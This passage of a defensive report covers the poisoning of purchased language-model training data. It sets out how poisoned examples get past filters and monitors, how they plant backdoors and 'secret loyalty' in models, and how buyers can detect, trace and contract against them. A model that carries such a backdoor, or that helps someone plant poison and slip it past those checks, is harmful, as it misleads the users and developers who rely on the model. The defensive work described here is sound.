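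- They varied the amount of poison for one attack. The filter missed it at all four rates they tried below 5%, while 250 pairs in 200,000 is 0.125%.
- An attacker who knew about the filter and varied the wording reduced the share of poison it removed to 13% in one test.
- From datasets with no poison at all, the filter removed 5% to 10% of the examples, or 20% when the data came from a mixture of sources.

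At those rates, the filter would remove between 10,000 and 40,000 pairs from an honest vendor's delivery of 200,000. Li and colleagues caution that removing an example does not prove malice, so a buyer could hardly use the result to accuse a vendor. The filter would also need a redesign for preference pairs, which have no pictures to compare with the text.

Shi and colleagues built their filter for preference pairs, but it covers only safety. It uses features inside a reward model that are connected with safe and unsafe behaviour to score how much safer the preferred answer is than the rejected one. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of unpoisoned data raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2. Reversing a pair's label reverses the sign of its score, so a reversed safety label should fall to the bottom of the ranking. This depends on the reward model having been trained on clean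 data. For other subjects, the buyer would first have to decide what to look for.

Model-based filters have often done badly on poison that looks harmless. Boisvert and colleagues screened their poisoned agent traces with four guardrail models, which developers train to recognise harmful content. The table shows the results alongside those of two filters that Draganov and colleagues tested without giving the filters any information about the attack. A useful filter flags poisoned items much more often than honest ones.

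| Filter and data | Poisoned items flagged | Honest items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four guardrail models, web browsing (Boisvert and colleagues) | 0.1% to 7.5% | 0.1% to 9.3% |
| Four guardrail models, tool use (Boisvert and colleagues) | 0% to 7.8% | 0.2% to 51.8% |
| Unusual word frequencies, short answers (Draganov and colleagues) | 4.1% to 5.1% | 3.6% |
| Language model as judge, short answers (Draganov and colleagues) | 0.1% to 1.2% | 7.8% |

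The guardrail model flagged 51.8% of clean tool-use data because of the addresses and credit card numbers in it, which are a normal part of those tasks. Sending an address to a server can be correct or can be theft, depending on the conversation, so a filter has to take the task into account as well as the text.

In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues planted the poison in websites that the agent visited, and the malicious instructions stayed visible in the traces. One guardrail model, AprielGuard, caught 69.3% of this poison and flagged no honest web data. It had caught only 3.2% of the less visible poison. Even at the 69.3% rate, about 380 of 1,242 poisoned examples would remain in the data (the paper gives 372), and about 225 had been enough for the attack to begin working.

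### Two results that seem to disagree

Draganov and colleagues (2026) report that their attack survived all eleven data-level defences they tested. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that a language model could pick out poisoned training examples even when these made up about 3% of the data.

Of the eleven defences, one was a control that removed 10% of the data at random. The others included word counts, language-model judges, tests that look for unusual clusters or outliers, and rewriting every answer with another model. Even a judge given an exact description of how the attack worked and which subject it promoted flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. For the attack that promoted Ronald Reagan, the success rate in GPT-4.1 was 80% after the random removal, 64% after the informed judge and 60% after the rewriting. Only a classifier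 trained on real examples of the poison completely stopped an attack, one of four on a smaller model, and no actual buyer would have such examples. The same kinds of judge had caught every poisoned example in several older attacks, so the defences weren't simply badly made.

Lamerton and Roger used poisoned conversations to make a model loyal to one politician, so that it encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful action in the politician's favour. They mixed these conversations with ordinary ones and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture, from 1 to 5, for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% one of three.

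Most of the difference comes from what the poison looks like. Any attentive reader would notice a conversation that urges someone towards political violence. Draganov and colleagues' examples are short, ordinary answers to ordinary questions. They saw nothing suspicious in them, though they didn't formally test human reviewers. They suspect that the influence lies in slight habits of wording spread across thousands of answers, but they haven't identified the cause. Lamerton and Roger accept that subtler attacks might also get past their monitor.

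The two groups also measured different things. Lamerton and Roger counted how many of the top-rated conversations were poisoned, which doesn't show how much poison the monitor missed. A sample of 100 conversations from their first mixture should contain about 12 poisoned ones. The monitor gave five of those the top rating, so it probably found less than half. Draganov and colleagues filtered the data, trained a model on the rest and checked whether the model still had the planted preference. A filter that finds 40% of the poison can do well on Lamerton and Roger's measure and still leave enough in the data to plant the preference.

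A buyer deciding whether to accept a delivery needs something closer to the first test, because one confirmed example of incitement to violence is enough reason to send the whole delivery back. A buyer who wants to clean the delivery and keep it has to pass the second test.

Even the encouraging result weakens when poison is rarer. In each of Lamerton and Roger's samples, the monitor gave its top rating to two honest conversations, about 2% of the honest ones. If it kept that rate and found 40% of the poison in a delivery of 200,000 items, 250 of them poisoned, it would give the top rating to about 100 poisoned items and 4,000 honest ones. These are rough estimates from tiny samples, and honest expert work may contain fewer alarming passages than the public chat logs in those samples. People could still check 4,100 items much faster than 200,000, and they would soon find some of the poison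 if it were this blatant.

### How accurate a filter would have to be

Banerjee and Aarne use a short calculation to argue that even an extraordinarily accurate filter can let through enough poison. It goes like this:

1. The 250 documents that poisoned models in pretraining, at 1,150 tokens each, come to about 287,000 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
2. If a filter catches 99.9% of poison, only one token in 1,000 gets through, so the attacker must plant about 287 million.
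3. A model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on the usual 20 tokens per parameter, reads 100 trillion tokens.
4. The attacker therefore needs to control 0.00029% of the training text. If the filter catches only 99%, this falls to 29 million tokens, or 0.000029%.

Banerjee and Aarne's arithmetic is right, but their figure for the length of a poisoned document is too low. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, or 420,000 in total. The attacker would then need 420 million tokens (0.00042% of the text) against the better filter and 42 million (0.000042%) against the other. These totals are 46% higher than Banerjee and Aarne's, but the difference hardly affects their argument.

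Two more important assumptions are that 250 documents are enough to poison a model with 5 trillion parameters and that the filter catches or misses each document independently. Nobody has shown the first for a model that large, nearly 400 times the size of the largest that Souly and colleagues trained. The second is doubtful because an attacker's documents usually resemble each other. A filter may therefore catch nearly all of them or hardly any, and an attacker who finds one version that passes can make more like it.

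Banerjee and Aarne note that they also assume the filter never removes honest data. If it wrongly removed 1%, the developer would lose a trillion tokens.

The same calculation is more encouraging for purchased data. An attacker who needs m poisoned items to survive a filter that catches a share t must plant m/(1 − t). If 250 must survive and the filter catches 99%, the attacker must plant 25,000, which is an eighth of a 200,000-pair delivery. The filter would flag nearly all of them, and the buyer would know something was badly wrong. At 99.9%, the attacker would need 250,000, more than the whole delivery contains. On the open web, an attacker can add as many pages as necessary, and the developer has no supplier to question when the filter removes them.

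Some filters caught 99% or more of particular kinds of poison, including kinds that looked harmless, but a buyer doesn't know which kind an attacker will choose. Draganov and colleagues' informed judge caught at most 5.8% of the poison in their own attack. With that filter, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned items to survive has to plant only about 265.

An attacker who knows how a filter works can design poison to pass it, and an insider can weaken the filter. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping how the filter works secret, dividing the work among separate teams and requiring several people to approve any change. They also suggest planting harmful samples that the filter should catch. If it catches them, the buyer knows it still works on that kind of poison, but if they get through, somebody may have replaced or damaged it.

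## Certificates, contracts and tracing a fault after training

Because inspection can miss poisoned data, buyers also ask vendors for promises. The NSA guidance advises buyers to strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that a supplier's systems are free from "known compromised data". Signing a certificate takes little effort, so its value depends on what the vendor did before signing and what the vendor owes the buyer if the statement is false.

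### What "known" leaves out

Because "known" covers only what the vendor has already found out, later discoveries don't make a certificate false. If the annotator whom the garden centre bribed confesses in October, a certificate from September was still true when the vendor signed it. This wording gives vendors a slight incentive not to look for poison, because a vendor that has never looked can sign as honestly as one that checks every delivery, and it is less likely to find something that would stop it from signing.

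The guidance uses different wording for curators, the people who assemble a dataset. They should be able to certify, to the best of their ability, that the dataset contained no malicious or inaccurate material when they published it. This wording omits "known", but a curator who can't recognise poisoned data can still sign. It is also too strict for preference data. Any delivery of 100,000 judgements includes some inaccurate ones, so an honest vendor could sign only by relying on the phrase "to the best of their ability".

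The same document later suggests, more usefully, that curators would ideally attest to their filtering methods and supply evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. A buyer could ask for a certificate that names the checks, the dates and the results, and that obliges the vendor to report anything it discovers afterwards. The contract can also define "known" to include whatever those checks would have revealed, so that a vendor that skipped them could not plead ignorance.

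### Auditors whom the seller pays

Many buyers prefer a certificate from an outside auditor. In the American software industry, this is usually a SOC 2 report, for which accountants examine a company's controls. A Type I report covers how the controls are designed, and a Type II report covers whether they worked over a period of months. The company being examined normally chooses and pays the auditor.

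In March 2026 this arrangement came under suspicion because of Delve, a firm that sells software for obtaining such reports. An anonymous employee of one of Delve's customers made the original allegations in *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), after analysing 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, most or all of them drafts. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them. All 259 Type II reports contained the same tests and conclusions, with the same word missing. Some drafts included the auditor's verdict before the customer had supplied a signature or a description of its business. One of these was for a company called "g", apparently a test entry.

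Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company fakes reports. Delve says it gives customers a draft, that licensed auditors then test the controls independently, and that only those auditors issue the final report and opinion. It also says similar wording is normal because companies adopt standard sets of controls, and that its ready-made board minutes and policies are templates for customers to edit.

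Standard controls don't easily explain why all 259 companies had the same results, though they would explain why the companies promised the same things. According to every Type II report, the company had made no significant changes to people, roles or responsibilities during the period. If each company independently had a 99% chance of making no such changes, there would be about a 7% chance that all 259 made none. If each had a 90% chance, the odds would be about one in 700 billion. When deepdelver compared one customer's draft report with the final version, the only difference was the auditor's digital signature, and deepdelver says the same is true of the others. This weakens an answer Delve could give, that these reports were drafts and the auditors did their testing later.

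Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that the company had fallen short of its own standards. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he announced free repeat audits, the removal of some audit firms from Delve's network and a halt to any automation that touched the auditors' work. He maintained that the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. He also said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences to steal the documents, though such a theft would not make the documents false.

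The affair is linked to the annotation trade through LiteLLM, the library behind the Mercor breach. LiteLLM advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certificates, and TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the certification. LiteLLM has since chosen another compliance firm and promised to find independent auditors. A stricter auditor might have objected to the permanent publishing credentials that the attackers stole, but nobody has shown that one would have.

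Even an honest SOC 2 report may not cover what a buyer of annotations needs checked. These reports can address security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is compulsory. A vendor can therefore hold a clean report even if the auditor never checked whether its export script changes labels, which would come under processing integrity. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises customers to ask which systems a report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since, and how independent the auditor was. Buyers of annotations should also check that the report covers the labelling tool and any subcontractors.

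Delve first offered deepdelver's employer a SOC 2 package for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 with a second certification and a penetration test included. $6,000 can't pay for many hours of an accountant's time. A buyer who spends millions on annotations could hire its own auditor, choose which sessions to examine and receive the results directly. The vendor may object to showing its systems to a customer's auditor, but a confidentiality agreement usually resolves the objection.

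### Contract terms that make evidence usable

A hash or a custody record helps a buyer only if the vendor has kept the material it refers to and is obliged to produce it. The buyer has to write both duties into the contract before work starts, because a vendor accused of selling poisoned data has little reason to volunteer its logs.

An audit clause should let the buyer's auditor pick sessions at random and see all the records for each one: the login, the face check, the screenshots, the first labels and the payment to the annotator. Payment records can reveal, for example, that 40 annotator accounts are paid through one bank account. The auditor can identify annotators by pseudonym in its report, so the buyer never learns their names. The clause also needs to set a deadline for handing over records and require the vendor to stop deleting anything relevant as soon as the buyer reports a problem.

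Retention is harder, since the buyer wants records to last as long as any model trained on the data, and annotators have good reasons to want theirs deleted. European privacy law lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it. Keeping more data also makes a breach more damaging. One class action after the Mercor breach covers more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The buyer and vendor can reasonably agree to treat each kind of record differently. The vendor could delete face videos after a few months, keep the pseudonymous custody records for the life of the model, and deposit the list linking pseudonyms to people with an escrow agent, who releases a name only under agreed conditions. The escrow also protects the buyer if the vendor goes bankrupt.

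If the contract binds only the vendor, the vendor can easily avoid its duties by subcontracting the work. The contract should require the vendor to name every subcontractor, hold each to the same record-keeping and audit terms, and take responsibility for their work as if it were its own.

Breach clauses usually concern stolen personal data, so most would not require a vendor to report that an intruder had changed labels. After the Mercor breach, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company would communicate with customers and contractors directly "as appropriate". A buyer would do better with a fixed deadline, such as 72 hours, starting when the vendor suspects a break-in. The notice should state whether the intruder could change data as well as read it, which deliveries were in progress and when the vendor last sealed them. The buyer can then keep the affected files out of training.

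A warranty is a promise about the goods, and a vendor can be liable under it even if it did nothing wrong. If the vendor warrants that its own vetted annotators made every judgement, the buyer need only show that somebody else made some of them, not that anyone at the vendor knew. A vendor could also warrant that the data contains no poison. This would not make the claim provable, but it would make the vendor liable if poison turned up. Most vendors will refuse to give this warranty or will charge for it.

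Suppose a delivery costs $1 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor, which would cost the buyer $20 million in retraining and lost business. The expected loss is $20,000, or 2% of the price, so a vendor might accept the risk for a modest fee. But many contracts cap liability at the price paid, and under such a cap the buyer would recover at most $1 million of the $20 million. An indemnity, under which the vendor also covers claims by outsiders such as the buyer's customers, is worth no more than the vendor or its insurer can pay. The time limit on claims should run from the discovery of the fault, as far as local law allows, because a backdoor may stay hidden for years.

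Finally, the contract should state that both sides accept a countersigned seal as proof of what the vendor delivered. Without that clause, a court may need expert witnesses to explain Merkle trees before it can consider the labels.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on training data. Article 10 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to manage where their data comes from and how it is annotated, labeled and cleaned. The data must be as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate. Article 25 requires the makers to agree in writing with outside suppliers of components and services on what information and technical access the suppliers will provide. These suppliers probably include annotation vendors.

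None of these three duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline the Parliament updated in October 2026.

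The amendment did not change the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, such as large language models. They must publish a summary of the content they trained on and keep technical documentation, including the provenance of their data, for regulators who ask. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported, though models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act, the summary is meant to be broad rather than technically detailed, so a reader might learn that a developer bought human feedback but would not learn which delivery it came in.

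California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026, days after the AI company xAI sued to block it. Developers of generative AI available to Californians must post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, the types of labels, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and how the developer cleaned or processed it. The law requires disclosure but sets no standard for data integrity, so a developer can comply in full while training on tampered data.

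China comes closest to regulating annotation itself. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to write clear annotation rules, train annotators and check samples of their work for accuracy. A national standard on the security of generative-AI annotation, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers labelling platforms, rules, staff and the checking of finished labels. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, so companies need not follow it unless a contract or another rule requires it. A buyer in another country could use its headings in a contract.

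These laws mostly place duties on the company that builds the model. None requires an annotation vendor to prove to its customer that nobody altered a delivery, so for now the buyer has to write that requirement into the contract.

### From a bad answer back to a delivery

Suppose a user asks the finished model what to grow in a dark hallway, and it recommends the chain of garden centres. It does the same for a dark bathroom and a dark office, but not for a sunny balcony. The buyer now has an example of the bad behaviour, which it lacked during inspection. In this case, a text search of the training data for dark rooms and garden centres may find most of the poisoned data in minutes.

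When the connection is less obvious, the buyer can use data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, describe a method that follows directly from how training works. Let L(z) be the model's loss on a training example z, meaning how badly it predicts that example, and L(b) its loss on the bad answer b. One training step on z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The loss on b therefore falls by about

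η ∇L(z) · ∇L(b).

Suppose a toy model has two parameters, and the loss gradients for a training example and a bad answer are (2, −1) and (3, 1). Their dot product is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5, so one training step on the example at a learning rate of 0.01 reduces the loss on the bad answer by about 0.05, making that answer more likely. The method adds up these products over copies of the model saved during training and ranks the training examples by their totals. It works only if the buyer kept those copies.

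A ranking of training examples always puts some at the top, even if none of them caused the fault. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents a method that searches for the set of examples responsible for one known failure. The method groups the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters and makes the model unlearn one group. If the model still gives the wrong answer, that group probably didn't cause the failure, and the method rules it out. It then divides the remaining examples and repeats the test until it can rule out no more.

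The experiments covered six kinds of poisoning attack against image classifiers and malware detectors. Three changed labels and three left every label correct. Across all six, more than 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. At those rates, a search for 250 poisoned pairs would find 242 of them and wrongly flag about four clean ones. The experiments didn't include language models, though, and a classifier's single wrong label is much easier to trace than a chatbot's tendency to recommend one shop. Buyers of preference pairs should expect worse results until the method is tested on that kind of data.

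Attribution would probably struggle with the attack by Draganov and colleagues, because its influence seems to be spread across thousands of ordinary answers. The buyer can look for a bad delivery instead of bad examples. If one of 16 deliveries is poisoned, the buyer can train on eight of them and check for the behaviour to learn which half contains the poisoned one. Halving the suspect group each time identifies the delivery after four training runs. The search can fail if the poison is split across several deliveries and works only when they are combined, because training on either half alone may then not produce the behaviour.

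However the buyer finds the suspect pairs, it should test whether they caused the fault. It can retrain the model twice from its state before training on the purchased data, once without the suspect pairs and once without the same number of random pairs on similar subjects. If the model stops recommending the garden centre only in the first case, the suspect pairs very likely caused the fault. This test is practical for fine-tuning, which is a small part of a large model's training, but rarely for pretraining.

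Inclusion proofs then tie each suspect pair to a sealed delivery, and the custody records identify the sessions that produced them. Suppose 60 of 70 suspect pairs come from A-7731, one of 400 annotators who judged equal numbers of pairs. By chance, each annotator would have fewer than one suspect pair on average, so A-7731 needs investigating. The buyer should still ask how the vendor assigned the work. If A-7731 was the only gardener on the project, most pairs about houseplants would have gone to that account anyway. Where another annotator has only one suspect pair, the method may have flagged it by mistake.

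The vendor can now check A-7731's other sessions, look up the person behind the pseudonym and warn other customers who received that person's work. Finding out why the labels are wrong requires interviewing that person or checking who paid them.

### Proving what the buyer trained on

An inclusion proof shows that a pair was in the delivery, but the vendor may reply that this proves too little. It doesn't show that the buyer trained on that pair, trained on it only once, or excluded poisoned data from other sources. To get compensation, the buyer also needs evidence about its own training run.

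*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that certain data produced certain model weights. One of the paper's methods relies on the fact that a model briefly does unusually well on examples it has just seen. The developer hands over the order of the data and copies of the model saved during training, and the verifier checks that each copy does unusually well on the examples it saw last.

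Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that these traces can confirm that the developer used the declared data without revealing that it added other data. In their experiments, the 2023 method could not reliably detect added data. This is the form of cheating that matters most in a dispute over poisoned data, because the buyer could train on the vendor's whole delivery plus 250 poisoned pairs of its own.

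Their own system keeps a signed record of every update to the model:

1. Before each update, it takes a fingerprint of the model's parameters and of the optimiser's state, which is the running information that the training method uses to choose its next step.
2. It hashes the batch of data for that update in a way that lets a verifier later look for any fragment of text.
3. After the update, it takes the fingerprints again and chains the whole entry to the previous one.
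4. It repeats a random sample of updates, 1% in the main tests, and checks that the declared data and program give the recorded result.

Hashing billions of parameters at every step would take too long, so the system first projects them onto a smaller set of numbers. For two parameters w₁ and w₂, the projection might be 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂, which gives 2.2 for the values 1 and 2. Changing either parameter alone changes the result, but changing them to 1.8 and 1.4 still gives 2.2. Liu and Sharma prove that, in a real model, a hidden change has to alter many parameters at once. They also used an optimiser to look for harmful changes that would leave the fingerprint unchanged, and found none that meaningfully changed the model's output.

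Keeping the record increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a model with 2 billion parameters on two processors. This was the largest model tested, and commercial models can be hundreds of times larger.

Repeating only 1% of updates has a drawback that matters for small amounts of poison. If a buyer cheats in k updates, the chance of catching at least one is about

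1 − 0.99ᵏ.

The chance of detection is 92% if one poisoned pair appears in each of 250 updates, but only 1% if the buyer puts all 250 pairs in a single batch. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of any amount large enough to poison a model, but they spread the altered data evenly over the run. A single poisoned update might not be enough to plant a lasting backdoor, and the verifier can demand more checks. Training on 200,000 pairs in batches of 512 takes only 391 updates, so repeating every update would roughly double the compute for a fairly short run.

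The system also depends on a small program that holds the signing keys and runs on the buyer's machines. Its code is scrambled to stop the buyer from extracting the keys, and Liu and Sharma state that they assume nobody can break the scrambling. This is the weakest part of the design. The technique goes back to a 2003 scheme that other cryptographers broke the following year. A neutral party should run the program if a lot of money is at stake.

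A zero-knowledge proof avoids the assumption but takes far more computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that proving each training step takes 17 to 31 seconds when fine-tuning adjusts only a small set of added parameters. The finished proof takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. If a step covers 2,048 tokens and a pair has about 1,250, then 200,000 pairs need around 122,000 steps, or 24 to 44 days of proving on one machine. The buyer could divide the work among many machines, and might do so for a large claim.

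Either kind of proof covers only the training run it records. If the buyer started from an open model that already had the backdoor, the record of the buyer's own training would be accurate but would not show the backdoor's source. Both sides should therefore test the starting model for the same behaviour.

### When the buyer is the one who cheats

A buyer might falsely blame a vendor to get a refund for data it no longer needs, or to hide that its own engineer planted a backdoor. The crudest method is to reverse some labels after delivery and then complain. Checking the data against a seal that both sides signed at delivery reveals the change immediately.

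A cleverer buyer can cheat without altering any pair. Suppose the delivery contains 300 honest pairs about dark rooms, and in 30 of them the annotators happened to prefer the answer that names the garden centre. The buyer discards the other 270 and trains on the 30 many times over. The model learns to recommend the garden centre, and every pair the buyer shows the court has a valid inclusion proof. Only evidence about the training run can show that the buyer left out 270 pairs and repeated the rest.

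To settle such a case, somebody has to see the full list of training data. Liu and Sharma distinguish a verifier who sees the data from one who sees only the final weights, and only the first can test a claim that the developer left certain examples out. AI developers won't show that list to a vendor that also works for their rivals, so the contract should name an independent expert who may inspect the list in confidence. A buyer that refuses the inspection should lose the right to claim for damage to its model, though it could still reject the delivery on other grounds.

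| What happened | Evidence that helps | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer reversed labels after delivery | The root that both sides signed | The altered pairs were not in the delivery |
| The buyer trained on a misleading selection | A full record of the training run | Which pairs the buyer left out or repeated |
| The poison was in the buyer's other data | The same record, and training again without the vendor's pairs | The fault persists without the delivery |
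| The buyer's instructions caused the bias | The version of the instructions that the buyer signed | The annotators did as the buyer asked |
| Somebody at the vendor changed labels before sealing | The annotators' session signatures | The sealed labels differ from those the annotators signed |
| An annotator took a bribe | Bank records and messages | Who paid, if investigators can find out |

The table includes the instructions because a custody record that only the vendor signs can't protect the vendor here, since the vendor could have written a new version of them after the complaint. The buyer should sign each version of the instructions on issuing it, along with the hashes of the prompts and answers the buyer supplies.

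A dishonest buyer could also be behind the case in the last row of the table. If the buyer bribed the annotator through a friend claiming to work for a garden centre, the pairs would be in the sealed delivery, the session signatures would be valid, and an honest record of training would show that these pairs caused the fault. A vendor that had warranted its data to be free of poison would have to pay unless it could trace the bribe to the buyer. Vendors therefore have good reason to limit such warranties and to exclude faults that the buyer caused.

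## A worked purchase of 200,000 preference pairs

A vendor that only supplies people has much less to prove than one that also runs the software, keeps the records and exports the file. A buyer can therefore prevent some disputes by changing how it buys. The purchase in this section and its prices are invented. A developer wants human judgements on 200,000 pairs of answers, and 400 annotators will judge 500 pairs each. At 40 seconds a pair, each person will work for about five and a half hours. The vendors charge $2 per judgement, or $400,000 in total.

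### Arranging the work

The buyer first decides to run the labelling on its own platform. The vendors find, vet and pay the annotators, who log in to the buyer's site. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early example, in which the researchers hired people through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge but built their own website and chose who judged what. The buyer doesn't use the vendor's database or export script, so it needs no proof that they handled the labels faithfully. A subcontractor also can't send back a finished file. The buyer has to pay for software, support and security, perhaps $100,000 if it adapts an existing tool, though it can reuse the platform. The main weakness is that the buyer's own engineers can now change any label. The platform also can't verify who is at the annotator's keyboard.

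The platform assigns pairs to annotators at random. Suppose 300 of the 200,000 pairs mention a dark room. An annotator with 500 pairs will see fewer than one of these on average, and hardly anyone will see more than four, so the garden centre's bribed annotator could no longer corrupt 250 judgements about dark rooms. Random assignment has almost no drawback if every annotator can judge every pair, but some pairs need specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of about 40,000 preference pairs from NVIDIA, for which annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience to judge code. If only ten of the 400 annotators know about plants, the platform has to divide the 300 pairs among those ten, and a bribed one will see about 30 of them.

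No account may judge more than 500 pairs, or 0.25% of the order. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a team of about 40 contractors, who would each have done 2.5% of the work if they had shared it equally. A low cap is expensive because more people need training. If each annotator needs one paid hour of training at the same rate, training 400 people costs $72,000, compared with $7,200 for 40 people judging 5,000 pairs each. The cap applies to accounts rather than people, so someone who rents ten accounts can judge 5,000 pairs.

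Four vendors supply 100 annotators each. The platform assigns pairs at random across all four, so each vendor's annotators see about a quarter of the pairs on any common subject. The buyer has to negotiate four contracts and may lose a volume discount, which would cost it $20,000 if the discount were 5%. The vendors may also be less separate than they look, since they can share a subcontractor or recruit the same freelancers.

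Honest vendors can differ too. In the NVIDIA data, annotators from Scale AI tended to give firm preferences, while those from another vendor, Translated, more often rated one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently or that Translated's prompts were easier. They can't tell which, because the two vendors judged different kinds of prompts. Assigning prompts to vendors at random would have ruled out the second explanation.

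Finally, the buyer gets second labels on 10% of the pairs, 50 from each annotator's 500. It hires 40 people independently of the four vendors to do this, for $40,000 in total. The platform chooses these pairs only after the first label arrives, so an annotator can't label honestly only the pairs that will be checked. NVIDIA's project used three to five annotators for every pair, which would cost $1.2 million to $2 million here. In the summarisation project, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually bought one label per pair to cover more pairs.

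### An intruder changes 300 labels after sealing

The platform seals new labels every hour and sends the seal to an outside log. After the project ends, an intruder gets into the buyer's storage and changes the labels on all 300 pairs about dark rooms.

The buyer finds out the next time its training program loads the data, because the seal check fails and the stored hashes identify the 300 altered pairs. The buyer restores them from a backup. All 300 mention a dark room, which is a good clue to what the intruder wanted.

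The second labels would not have revealed this attack. Only about 30 of the 300 pairs have a second label. If honest annotators disagree on 27% of pairs, the buyer expects 5,400 disagreements among its 20,000 second labels, with a standard deviation of 63. The intruder would add only about 14 disagreements.

Changing the labels before sealing would take much longer. If annotators work 160 hours over four weeks, about 1,250 labels arrive each hour, and only about two concern dark rooms. To reach all 300, the intruder would have to stay in the system for the whole project.

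### One annotator reverses 250 of 500 labels

A dishonest annotator now reverses half of their judgements. Every signature and seal is valid, because the annotator did submit these labels. To detect the reversals, the buyer has to compare these labels with the second labels, and it needs to know how often honest people disagree.

The 27% comes from the InstructGPT paper, whose annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A separate group that had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. *TaP* (2025) had three doctoral students judge 300 pairs of answers in Chinese, and any two of them agreed on 77% to 80%. In *TASTE* (2026), which covers graphic design, a single designer matched the majority of a five-person panel 74% of the time. That figure is a little too high because the majority includes the designer's own vote.

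People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests that an annotator giving a different answer the second time is poor evidence of dishonesty.

Let p be the rate at which honest annotators disagree, and f the share of labels that someone has reversed. A reversed label disagrees with an honest second label whenever the original would have agreed, so the expected number of disagreements among 50 second labels is

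50 × [(1 − f)p + f(1 − p)].

For an honest annotator, f is 0 and the expected number of disagreements is 50 × 0.27 = 13.5, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.27 × 0.73), or about 3.1. For the dishonest annotator, f is 0.5 and the expected number is 25, which is 3.7 standard deviations above the honest average. An honest annotator would have 25 or more disagreements about once in 2,200 cases.

The buyer can see this as soon as the second labels arrive, before any training. It has to choose a cutoff, because the dishonest annotator's count will vary around 25. If it investigates everyone with 20 or more disagreements, it has a 94% chance of including the dishonest annotator, along with about 13 honest ones. It can then have each suspect's 500 pairs judged again, at $1,000 per suspect. An honest annotator should have about 135 disagreements out of 500, give or take ten, and the dishonest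 one about 250.

Even 250 disagreements don't prove sabotage, since someone who clicks at random also disagrees half the time. The buyer could look for a subject on which the annotator is nearly always wrong. If it finds none, it can discard the 500 labels and ask the vendor to investigate the person. It shouldn't discard every suspect's labels without the second round, because the summarisation researchers found that leaving out workers with poor agreement did not improve their reward model.

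The test is less reliable when the judgements are harder. In the summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The table shows how the honest disagreement rate affects the test, and includes an account with only 25 reversed labels, as in the next attack.

| Honest disagreement rate | Honest annotator, out of 50 | 250 of 500 labels reversed | 25 of 500 labels reversed |
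|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10, give or take 2.8 | 25 | 11.5 |
| 27% | 13.5, give or take 3.1 | 25 | 14.7 |
| 35% | 17.5, give or take 3.4 | 25 | 18.3 |

At 35%, the dishonest annotator is only 2.2 standard deviations above the average, and several honest annotators out of 400 will do as badly. The buyer should therefore compare annotators who judged similar material, and estimate the honest rate from its own second labels instead of using the 27% from another project.

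Software can make part of this comparison during training. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) presents a method that learns a trust score for each annotator together with the reward model. It ignores annotators whose labels carry no information and inverts the labels of those who are consistently wrong. An annotator who reverses exactly half of their labels would probably get a trust score near zero. The method works only if most annotators are reliable. Otherwise it can learn the reverse of the true preferences, because reversing every preference and every trust score fits the data equally well.

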